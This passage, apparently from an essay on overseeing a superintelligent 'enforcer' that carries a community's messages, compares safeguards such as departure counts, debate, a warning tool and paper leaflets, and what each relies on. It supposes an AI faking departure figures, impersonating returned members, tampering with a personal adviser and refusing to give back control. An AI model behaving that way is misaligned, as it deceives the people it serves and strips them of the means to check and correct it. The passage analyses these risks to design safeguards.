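| Counting departures | How many people left after each text | Whether it also spoke to members privately |
| Debate | Whether the arguments answer each other | Whether the records are genuine and the debaters independent |
| Warning tool | Some crude tactics | The informant's plan |
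| Personal adviser | Gaps and contradictions in the published texts | Whether it has tampered with the adviser |
| Guaranteed return | Whether people who ask to return can do so | Whether everyone who wanted to return was able to ask |

The warning tool depends most directly on the enforcer's honesty, because it succeeded in the experiment by reading the manipulator's plan. The lottery depends on that honesty least, as long as a mechanical rule generates the pool and members can compare what they received with the published text.

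Even the middle column depends on outsiders having computers the enforcer doesn't run, records it can't alter and ways to talk that don't pass through it. An enforcer that carried every message and kept every record could invent the departure figures and impersonate the people who had returned. Communities would need to keep control of some of these safeguards from the beginning, because they could hardly get them back from a superintelligence that refused to return them. Some can be very simple. If the leaflets are on paper, Mara can put hers beside her cousin's and look for differences, which she could never do with two private conversations.
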